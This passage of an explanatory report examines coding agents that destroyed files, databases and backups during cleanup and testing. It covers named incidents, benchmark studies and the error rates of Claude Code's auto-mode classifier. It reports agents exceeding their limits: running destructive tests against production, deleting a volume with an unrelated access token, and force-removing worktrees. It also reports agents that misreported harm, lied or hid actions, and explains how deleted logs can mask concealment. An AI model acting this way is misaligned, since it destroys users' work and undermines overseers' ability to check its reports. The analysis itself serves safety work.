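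Some steps can only be compensated for loosely. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of a letter, which the sender cannot unsend but can follow with a second letter explaining the mistake.

An agent's session is much like a saga, since each tool call takes effect at once and other people can respond to it before the agent has finished. Suppose an agent creates a branch on a shared server, opens a request for colleagues to review it, and emails them, but the user then cancels the task. The agent can send a correction, close the request and delete the branch. The colleagues will still have two emails, and the closed request stays in the project's records. The agent cannot fully comply with an instruction to "put everything back as it was", so it should say which effects remain. Trying harder to comply can only do more damage, for example by deleting the discussion.

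Deleting the branch is the risky step. If a colleague has added a commit since the agent created the branch, a compensation that would have been correct earlier now destroys the colleague's work. A programmer who writes compensations in advance can include a check for new commits, but an agent usually improvises them at the end, when it knows least about what has happened in the meantime.

Compensations can also fail, and Garcia-Molina and Salem considered what to do when one contains a bug. One of their answers was to hand the problem to a person. An agent that has just made a mistake is in a similar position, but it is often both permitted and inclined to try another command.

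### Undoing a misplaced backup

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 deleted a user's profile folder while trying to remove a misplaced backup. All the damage came from this attempt to undo an earlier mistake. The agent had misread a Windows path, which explains why it chose that folder but not why it needed to delete anything.

A backup in the wrong place does almost no harm, because it only takes up disk space and leaves the originals where they were. The agent could have made a second copy in the right place, checked it, and told the user about the first. Even if it had been right about the path, deleting the misplaced copy before making a good one would have left the user with no backup while the agent ran forced deletions on the same disk.

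The undo also went far beyond the action it was supposed to reverse. Undoing a copy means removing the copied files. Removing the whole folder is correct only if the agent created it and nobody has put anything else in it. The agent could have checked by listing the folder's contents. A folder it had made a few minutes earlier would have held only the backup, whereas a user's profile normally holds years of documents, downloads and program settings.

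### Resetting a database for a test

Software tests routinely restore data, often to a state it has never been in before. An integration test checks that several parts of a program work together, including its database. The database's contents must be known exactly at the start. If a test registers one customer and then checks that there is exactly one, a leftover row from an earlier test makes it fail. Many test suites therefore begin by deleting every table, recreating them empty and loading a few sample records.

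Such a routine is designed to delete everything in the database because it is meant to run on one that exists only for testing. Its commands don't identify that database. The program usually reads the database's address from a settings file or an environment variable, and if the address leads to the live system, the routine empties the live system and fills it with sample customers.

In July 2026 the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), the model ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked. Most likely, the tests reset whatever database the project's settings pointed to, and those settings held the production address. If so, the agent may not have been trying to delete anything that mattered. Developers run tests to check that a change works, and agents learn to do the same.

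This makes the case different from a cleanup that goes too far. Nobody had asked for anything to be removed, and a test command such as `npm test` contains no word that suggests deletion, so a check that looks for `rm -rf` or a forced reset would let it through. But the word "destructive" suggests that the agent knew the tests would erase data. If so, it had a clear reason to find out which database it was connected to, and it could normally have done so with one short query.

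Some web frameworks protect against this mistake. Django's test runner creates a separate database whose name starts with `test_` and uses that instead of the one in the settings. Rails records in each database whether it is a production database, and its commands for dropping or rebuilding a database won't run on a production one unless someone overrides the check. The Rails method protects better against a wrong address because the record is stored with the data. Neither method helps if an agent writes its own reset script that connects to the database without going through the framework.

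Another technique is to run each test inside a transaction and roll it back at the end. The rollback undoes only the test's own changes, so existing records survive even if the test is connected to the wrong database. This works only if all the test's changes stay inside that transaction, which is often impossible when the program under test saves data through several connections at once. Developers tend to reset the whole database in those cases, so the most realistic tests are often the ones that would do the most damage if run against the wrong database.

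*The Agentic Blast Radius* attributes every reported GPT-5.6 deletion to full-access mode without a sandbox, although OpenAI said only that this was the most common setting. A sandbox protects a database on another machine by blocking network access. Confining file edits to the project folder would not help, because an agent can empty a remote database without changing any local files. Users who turn on network access so that an agent can install packages may also be letting it reach the production database, if the project folder contains the password.

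## Whether a request to clean up authorises a deletion

A user who tells an agent to "clean up" authorises some deletion, but the phrase describes only the result, so the agent has to choose what to delete. Agents have misjudged what a vague request covered, exceeded limits users had set, and started cleanups nobody wanted. In Bruno Lemos's case, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

### Vague requests

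In one case from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in Git, and it can exist on the user's computer (local), on a shared server (remote), or both. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the local branches, whose removal would not have affected colleagues.

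The agent could inspect the branches to see when somebody last changed each one, but it had to ask or guess how old the user considered "old" and whether the request extended to the server.

In tests, agents mostly guess what a request authorises. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 32 versions of each of 69 requests, including requests to delete stale branches and remove a worktree. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and how far a mistake would spread, but the correct action stayed the same. With confirmation prompts turned off, agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Most of the requests were deliberately unclear, so the rates in everyday use should be lower.

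The agents were almost as willing to act when the wording pointed to a shared or production system, even though more certainty is needed when a mistake would do more harm.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were junk, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted `.env.old`, though a careful agent would have deleted only the junk and asked about the rest.

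They also ran 76 scenarios in two versions, with and without a paragraph stating what the user consented to. In Claude Code, removing the paragraph raised the share of runs with an unauthorised action from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6. In a larger set of 500 scenarios that also varied other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Stating what the user consented to seems to help, but it is unclear by how much.

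### Exceeding a limit

In early 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked to delete "temporary Microsoft Office files", and he agreed. It then deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that there were more than 15,000 photos.

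The details suggest that the loss happened during the reorganising, for which Davidov had approved no deletion, rather than while the agent was deleting temporary files, which it had permission to do. Davidov said the agent had been trying to rename something. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quotes the agent's explanation that its script ran `rm -rf` on what the agent thought was "a separate empty folder". The agent may not have treated removing an empty folder as a deletion that needed consent.

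The agent could have used `rmdir` instead, which on a Mac removes a folder only if it is empty. The command would have failed on the folder of photos and revealed the mistake. Davidov got the photos back through an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days.

GPT-5.6 Sol also exceeded a clear limit when it deleted three virtual machines that the user had not named. In both cases a more precise request would probably not have helped, because the user had already said what the agent could delete.

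### Agreeing to an agent's offer

A user can also give vague consent to an offer that the agent wrote. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one stale worktree out of about 30, several of which held unfinished work. The agent removed it using `--force`, then offered to "clean up and remove the ones you don't need anymore". Gaubert replied, "Yeah go ahead." The agent ran a loop that force-removed all 29 remaining worktrees, along with their uncommitted changes.

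Gaubert accepts part of the blame and says that the agent took his words literally, but this is too generous to the agent. Its offer covered only the worktrees he no longer needed, and the loop had no step to identify them. Only Gaubert knew which they were, so the agent could not do what it had offered without showing him a list, which he had expected it to do.

The agent had kept the `--force` option from the first removal, where Gaubert says it was necessary because the folder was already gone. Without that option, Git would not have removed the worktrees with uncommitted changes, and the loop would have done roughly what he wanted.

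### Cleanup nobody asked for

In July 2026 the developer Joey Kudish reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had completed his task correctly and then begun a cleanup he had not requested. He said that a sub-agent received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from his home directory (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*). He recovered them from backups.

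Kudish does not explain why the cleanup started. The system prompt may have included a standing cleanup instruction, which a user might never see. Such an instruction would authorise the agent to delete its own scratch files, but not the user's files.

Sub-agents make unrequested work harder to catch. A sub-agent receives its task from the main agent in the place where a user's request would appear, so a task that the main agent invented looks authorised. Claude Code's auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's request is still available for comparison.

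*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up to the benchmark by Qu and colleagues, found unauthorised actions in 19.5% of harmless tasks. It used scenarios designed to provoke such behaviour, and many of the actions were not deletions.

### How auto mode judges consent

In auto mode, the agent can use tools that only read or search without review. It can also edit files inside the project without review, and the user can inspect those edits through version control. The reviewing model, called the classifier, judges most other actions, including shell commands, unless the user's settings already allow them. If the agent puts a deletion in a script, the classifier is supposed to judge what the script does, even if the command that runs it looks harmless.

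Anthropic tried showing the classifier the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls, in addition to the user's messages and the calls themselves. The classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The classifier first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err towards blocking. If that verdict is to block, it considers the same material again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second verdict is final.

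Its instructions treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. An agent's choice reflects what the agent thought would help, so it is weak evidence of what the user agreed to. In the branch case, the user mentioned only old branches, while the agent chose the server, the pattern and the batch deletion. These choices were related to the user's goal, but that is not enough to authorise them, because an overeager agent's harmful actions are usually related to the user's goal too.

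A user can authorise most destructive actions by asking for them specifically. Anthropic explains in its configuration guide that "clean up the repo" does not authorise a forced push, but "force-push this branch" does. Some actions, such as sending private data outside the organisation, stay blocked whatever the user says.

Gaubert's case shows a drawback of this design. The agent made its offer in ordinary text, which the classifier does not read, so the classifier would read "Yeah go ahead" without the question it answered. Under its rules it should then block the loop, because those words don't describe a deletion. But it should also block the deletion if the agent had listed three worktrees by name and Gaubert had agreed to exactly those, unless he repeated the names himself.

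### How often the classifier misjudges consent

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a harmless action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allows an overeager action (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks but more than doubles the misses, so about three-fifths of the final misses are actions that the first stage had stopped. The 17% amounts to about nine actions, and with so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

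In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes that a developer proposes to colleagues) as permission for a force push. It also treated a single earlier approval as permission for similar actions. This may explain why misses rise at the second stage, where the classifier can reason at more length and find a justification for the action. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

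Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases using 128 tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). Claude Code's automatic checker approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, compared with 93% for Codex and 80% for Qwen Code, another coding agent.

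In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent also tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a restriction that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned.

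The checkers could not have known about these restrictions, so their high miss rates show that they often let an agent act on a guess, not that they ignored what users said. A checker that blocked every guess would also have stopped the permitted deletions, and the user would then have had to say which files they meant.

Yang and colleagues next added one sentence to each request, giving the permitted environment, owner and part of the project. The checkers then judged the same recorded actions again:

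| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the added sentence | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(Claude Code's 67% comes from a second judgement of the same 24 actions that gave 54% the first time, so the exact figures are unstable.)

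Both kinds of error fell. A stricter or more lenient checker could not have reduced both with the same information. The agents also behaved better when they repeated the tasks with the added sentence, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably improve results.

Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key, so these results are about the best users could hope for. People often say "clean up" because they have not yet worked out what to delete. Some errors remained even after the limits were clear. In one run, the Codex checker approved 16 actions it had rated as poorly authorised, nearly always on the grounds that the action was small or reversible.

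### Rules for particular commands

In June 2026 Anthropic added rules to auto mode that define consent for particular commands. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (2026) dates them to version 2.1.183, and Anthropic's release note lists the details:

- Auto mode blocks `git reset --hard`, `git checkout -- .`, `git clean -fd` and `git stash drop` if the user did not ask to discard local work. The last of these deletes changes that the user has set aside for later.
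- It blocks `git commit --amend`, which replaces the latest commit, unless the agent made that commit in the same session.
- It blocks `terraform destroy` and two similar commands unless the user asked to destroy that specific stack, meaning a group of resources that the tool manages together.

These rules leave the classifier less room to infer consent from a general request. They might not have protected DataTalks.Club, though. Its duplicates and production system belonged to the same Terraform project, so a user who named that project would have authorised the destruction of both. The June list also omits `rm -rf` and the forced removal of worktrees, which leaves those commands to auto mode's other rules.

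By August, Anthropic was also giving the classifier the repository's current Git status before commands that could discard uncommitted work. This makes it easier to judge consent, because a user who asks for a reset may not realise that there are uncommitted changes to lose.

### Approval fatigue

An agent could avoid this guesswork by asking the user before every deletion, but only if the user read the questions. Gaubert could see the command for the loop before it ran, but he approved it without reading it because the agent had been reliable for weeks.

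Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone does not prove carelessness. To test whether people were reading the prompts, the company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 13.6% rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

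The testers worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and the classifier handles such commands well. Yang and colleagues found it far less reliable when a vague request seemed to permit a deletion.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own modes and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic used these findings to justify making auto mode the default. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

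Independent evidence also points to fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer detailed comments. The approval rate for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so a general increase in leniency does not explain the rise. Among the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 80 involved users who had approved everything automatically, and 31 involved prompts that did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files.

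In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, sometimes because of deadlines. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore treat approvals given out of tiredness as signs of trust. But some users who approve actions automatically still pay attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data showing that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

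Blocking too much does similar harm. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a second automatic reviewer to one that had wrongly approved a single request out of 1,215. The second reviewer caught that mistake but also rejected 171 requests that the user was entitled to make. They warn that repeated false refusals may lead people to turn the protection off. Many Claude Code users already bypass permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start that way.

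*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats a user's attention as a limited resource and argues that asking more often can make an agent less safe. Based on the results from Anthropic's testers, a user has roughly a 5% chance of stopping a dangerous command that comes up after 50 routine prompts. Suppose a filter instead shows the user only the few riskiest commands and includes the dangerous one 90% of the time. If the user is as alert as the testers were early in a session, the chance of stopping it is 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%, which is three times better but still poor.

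The agent's questions therefore have to be easier to judge as well as less frequent. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, but they show that users read some questions. Gaubert approved a shell loop without reading it. He would have been more likely to notice the problem in a list of the 29 worktrees that marked the ones with uncommitted changes.

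## Logs, backups and other traces that should stay

A user who reads every item on a deletion list can still approve deleting a file that should stay, because the files that show what an agent did, or that could be used to repair its mistakes, look a lot like clutter. An instruction to leave no trace, taken literally, covers all of these files.

### Why records look like residue

Suppose an agent is correcting the dates in a customer database. It saves a copy as `customers_backup.sql`, then runs a script that records each change in `changes.log`. When the task is finished, both files look like leftovers. The agent created them, its manifest lists them, no program refers to them, and most of what the backup holds is also in the live database.

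A week later, the user notices that the script swapped days and months in some records. The log shows which records the script changed, and the backup still has the correct dates. Unlike a test script, which is usually worthless once the tests pass, a backup becomes useful only when something has gone wrong, and people often discover that after the agent has finished. An agent that looks for duplicates is also likely to pick out backups, since they are meant to be copies.

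People made this mistake long before agents did. PostgreSQL, a database program, writes every change to a write-ahead log before it updates its tables, so that it can repeat the change after a crash. This log used to be in a folder called `pg_xlog`. According to the release notes for version 10 (2017), some users mistook the contents for inessential log files, deleted them and permanently lost data, so the developers renamed the folder `pg_wal`.

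Logs and backups can't always replace each other. When Claude Code followed junctions into a live project in September 2026, it destroyed most of the project's local Git history but not Git's index. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), Git could still list the names of thousands of files but no longer had their contents. A log that records only names and times can't restore a file's contents either.

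### Rebuilding from leftovers

Claude deleted Sebastien Guillemot's home directory while testing a safeguard. Guillemot recovered much of his work from files that a thorough cleanup would have removed. Besides GitHub, he lists session logs, worktrees, `/tmp` and the files of Nix, a tool for installing software, as sources. He had Codex piece the fragments together.

Session logs can help recover lost work because a harness typically records each tool call and its result, including the text of files the agent read and the edits it made. Someone with Monday's copy of a file can use the log to repeat Tuesday's edits. Logs can recover only what agents read or wrote, so they can't restore a photograph that no agent opened.

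Guillemot could have recovered fewer fragments if the automatic deletion he wanted for `/tmp` had already been working. He had good reason to want it, since a full disk stops all work, but it may be better to delete temporary files a few days after a session ends than immediately.

A database's write-ahead log may also help recover lost data when there is no backup. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer of the hosting company Railway describes losing a business's bookings, customer details and financial records to one database command. The customer doesn't say whether an agent ran it. The customer had no ordinary backups, but had copied the database's files before restarting anything and was trying to reconstruct the data from the write-ahead log. PostgreSQL reuses old log files as it runs, so the customer had to make that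 copy early. The customer closed the thread without reporting whether the attempt worked.

### William Baude's lecture notes

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes on constitutional law. When he came back from lunch, he found a message in which Claude admitted that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes.

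Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) describes Claude's message, which reported the deletion before Baude noticed it. Claude had found one wrong page reference but had not edited the notes. It said the files were still missing and asked whether Baude could restore them through Dropbox or wanted it to try. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) translates the message as saying that nobody could restore the files, but Sina's version fits better with the question about Dropbox. Baude did recover everything through Dropbox.

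None of these accounts identifies the operation that deleted the files. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes Claude blaming its "own carelessness", which doesn't explain what Claude was trying to do. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) adds that nobody has disclosed the model, the interface or the exact point of failure. Claude may have been removing temporary copies, but it may equally have botched a rename, so the case is evidence about recovery rather than cleanup.

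Cross attributes the recovery to Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach, and that is probably right. Dropbox copies deletions to a user's other devices, so a synchronised folder is not a backup by itself. But Dropbox also keeps deleted files for a limited time, usually at least 30 days, which saved the notes. An agent with control of Baude's Dropbox account might have been able to delete those copies too.

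Because of the time limit, it was important that Claude admitted the deletion promptly. Baude was teaching from the syllabus and would soon have noticed it was missing, but he might not have opened his 2023 notes for months. If Claude had tidied up and reported only the wrong page reference, Dropbox could have discarded the notes before he knew they were gone.

### How PocketOS lost its backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customers. It lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, and had no cleanup to do. When a password or key did not match, it decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers.

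The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and the host broadly agree on what happened next:

1. The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the account.
2. The agent used the token to send Railway a `volumeDelete` request. In its later explanation, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.
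3. Railway deleted the production volume at once. A person deleting it through the website's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind.
4. PocketOS lost access to the volume's backups as well. Crane puts the whole deletion at nine seconds.

They describe the last step differently. Crane says that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, and he cites a line that Railway's *Backups* lists as a known limitation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The same page describes the backups as copy-on-write. This kind of backup starts as a reference to the data already in storage, not a full second copy, and the system keeps an old piece of data only when the live version of that piece changes. This saves space and protects well against a bad edit, but the backup depends on storage that it shares with the original.

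Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He calls the operation a "cascading delete", which also removes whatever belongs to the thing being deleted, and says it made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. His description doesn't make clear whether the backup data was gone or only hidden. Railway has since added a delay to the deletion of backups as well as volumes, which suggests that the request did delete the backups or schedule their deletion. PocketOS could not restore them in either case.

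Crane restored the database from a three-month-old copy. That Saturday, people were arriving to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping his clients rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. These records weren't meant as backups, and they were incomplete. The payment system kept billing some recent customers who no longer had accounts in the restored database.

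Railway then recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the company also keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Its chief executive told Leib (*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, 2026) that his team restored PocketOS's data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. By then, Crane had waited more than 30 hours without knowing whether a recent copy existed. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that he apparently got everything back.

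### Backups within the agent's reach

Backups that an agent can delete may be lost along with the original, however many there are. Railway lets customers schedule daily, weekly and monthly backups, which it keeps for 6, 27 and 89 days respectively. The older backups help when somebody notices a mistake late, but not when one request removes the volume and all its backups together.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an agent deletes a certain database. If deleting the database also deletes its three backups, the chance of losing everything is still 1%. A single backup stored elsewhere, with its own independent 1% chance of loss, lowers that to 0.01%.

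A backup has to be stored where the agent doesn't have permission to change or delete it. A copy on another continent protects against a fire, but an agent with a token for the whole account may be able to delete it as easily as a copy in the same building. Similarly, a project's local Git history normally sits in a `.git` folder inside the project, so a command that deletes the project folder deletes the history too. A remote copy is safer if the agent can't overwrite it with a forced push.

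PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were each lucky that the hosting company had a copy its customer could not see. Other customers can't count on this. In the Railway forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for help after deleting a volume on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the same `volumeDelete` request was immediate and permanent.

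Railway has since closed that gap. In sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply confirms that a request to delete a volume now has the same two-day grace period as the dashboard. But the grace period doesn't cover deleting the data inside a volume. When docrocket-mad asked for the recovery that PocketOS had received, a forum reply explained that Railway could not roll back a command run within a working database. An agent that emptied every table would not trigger the grace period, because the volume would still exist.

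### Tidying and concealment

Suppose an agent runs a set of tests, three of them fail, and it deletes `test.log` before finishing. The agent is tidying up if it tells the user about the three failures, but concealing them if it says that every test passed. Someone who inspects the folder afterwards sees no log in either case.

An agent can hide something without meaning to deceive. It might follow a cleanup instruction, delete the log, and then write a summary that leaves out a failure it considered minor. The user is then misinformed and can no longer check the summary against the log.

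A rule that rewards the absence of traces makes deliberate concealment harder to detect, because honest agents then delete their logs too. Suppose an agent has something to hide in 1% of its sessions. The table uses invented figures to show how much a missing log would reveal under different rules:

| Rule on logs | Ordinary sessions in which the agent deletes its log | Sessions with something to hide in which it does | Chance that a missing log means something hidden |
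|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5% | 80% | 14% |
| Leave no trace | 95% | 100% | 1% |
| Always keep logs | 0.1% | 50% | 83% |

A missing log is a good reason to investigate if agents have to keep their logs, but under the leave-no-trace rule it is almost no evidence of a problem, since the chance of one stays at about the original 1%.

Training could make matters worse by unintentionally rewarding deception. An automatic grader that deducts points for leftover files would give the honest agent and the deceptive one the same score for tidiness. If the grader also searched the remaining logs for errors, an agent that deleted its logs would avoid both the deduction for leftover files and any penalty for errors in the logs.

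Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports rare cases in which earlier versions of the model tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

According to Collab365 Spaces, the Claude Code versions that Anthropic released around 7 and 8 July 2026 added a rule to auto mode that blocks an agent from tampering with session transcripts, the files in which the harness records the conversation and tool calls. Before that, a long-running agent could alter these files without anyone noticing. They are ordinary files in the user's account, so the agent's shell commands can reach them.

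The rule is easier to apply than most of auto mode's other rules because the reviewing model doesn't have to decide whether an agent wants to change a transcript to tidy up or to hide something. But the reviewing model can misjudge a command, so the rule is a weaker safeguard than storing the transcript where the agent has no permission to write. The rule is also part of auto mode, so it probably doesn't protect users who bypass permission checks.

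### Legal duties to keep and to erase

The EU's AI Act will make keeping logs a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work.

Two further articles set how long the logs must be kept. Article 19 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, and Article 26 to deployers, the organisations that use it in their work. Both must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, but this describes the system's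 design rather than what the system did on a particular day.

These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety checks under other EU laws. An ordinary coding agent on a developer's laptop is not normally high-risk, so the Act would not stop it from deleting its logs.

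Privacy law can limit how long organisations keep logs, because logs often contain personal data. An agent's transcript, for example, may include names, private emails or medical details from any file it opened. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, organisations may not keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. People can also ask them to erase it.

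A retention period resolves most of the conflict between keeping logs and erasing personal data. Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applications, and the agent's log records that it rejected an applicant on 10 January 2028. In March she asks the company to erase her data. The company should delete any copies of her CV that it no longer needs, including those in the agent's scratch files. It can normally keep the log entry until 10 July, because the right to erasure does not apply to data that the law requires an organisation to keep. After that, it has to delete the entry unless it has another valid reason to keep it, such as a pending legal claim.

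The company can reduce the conflict by logging less personal data, for example by recording an application number instead of a name and a full CV. It can also have a scheduled program delete each log when its retention period ends, so the agent never has to decide whether anyone still needs the record of what it did.

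## What incident studies and safety tests show

A single incident can show how a cleanup went wrong, but not how often cleanups go wrong or whether the instruction to clean up was the cause. To get a wider view, researchers have collected public reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic have measured how often their own models overstep. This work provides useful evidence about how agents damage files, but much weaker evidence about whether cleanup instructions cause the damage.

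### The 290 public reports

The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) come from GitHub, where developers file bug reports. The rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (11). The full set covers 13 harnesses, and Claude Code (97) and Codex (61) account for more than half of the reports.

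The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which somebody demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels. Their figures on harm cover the 207 incidents and exploits, leaving out reports where the answer to a question is unknown:

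| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote to files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Did the harm reach outside the project? | Yes 42% (system files 15%, user files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologised 21%, lied 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with a lot of effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |

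Bad writes, such as replacing a file's contents with a placeholder, were more common than deletions, so an agent that never deleted anything could still destroy a lot of work.

An agent's own account of its cleanup can be unreliable. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction is known, it didn't recognise the harm. One agent erased a file and immediately claimed that no problems had occurred.

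The figure of 83% for users who noticed immediately probably overstates how quickly people discover losses, because people can only report the losses they discover. The cases that users never noticed are in the data because security researchers reported them, and these typically involve stolen passwords and keys. Someone who finds an old document missing eight months after an agent deleted it may never connect the loss to the agent.

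### Where cleanup appears in the reports

Zhong and colleagues found that the model contributed to the problem in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. The counts overlap because a report can have several causes. They also include the 83 weaknesses, and the list contains many complaints about repeated permission prompts and sandboxes that block ordinary work. The harness's higher count therefore doesn't mean it caused the most data loss.

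Cleanup is not one of the causes in their scheme, and the cleanup failures are spread over several:

- "Wrong scope" (50 reports) covers agents that understood the task but went too far. It includes the Copilot agent that deleted all of a project's code when the user had asked it to delete only the files it had created.
- "Wrong goal" (76) includes agents that deleted files when the user had asked them to archive or rename them. One destroyed years of teaching materials this way while reorganising a folder.
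- "Incorrect tool use" (27) includes the agent that tried to delete an item named `~` and deleted the home directory.
- "Evicted" instructions (28) are ones that the agent lost when the harness compacted a long session.

About a dozen reports, or 4%, mention clearing, removing or tidying something in their one-line descriptions. In one, a user asked Google's Antigravity to clear a project's cache, and it wiped the whole `D:` drive. In another, a user asked the coding agent Cline to clean up a merge conflict (a clash between two sets of edits), and it deleted the user's home directory. A third user told Claude Code to remove a folder only if it was empty, but it ran `rm -rf` on the folder and deleted files that had no other copy.

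In all three cases, cleanup was the task the user had asked for. A Codex report is closer to the problem of a general tidiness rule, because the agent used `git restore` to discard the user's unrelated, uncommitted changes so that its pull request would be "clean". It is unclear from the description whether the agent was following an instruction or its own idea of good practice.

The collection also shows why people want agents to clean up. One sub-agent's output file grew to 851 GB and silently filled the disk. In another session, a part of Claude Code that collected output began reading its own file in a loop and wrote 696 GB in 23 minutes. On Windows, Claude Code also left files named `nul`, which users could not delete by normal means because the system reserves that name. In a separate report, the agent OpenCode ran `rmdir` on an item named `nul` and deleted every project folder on the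 `K:` drive.

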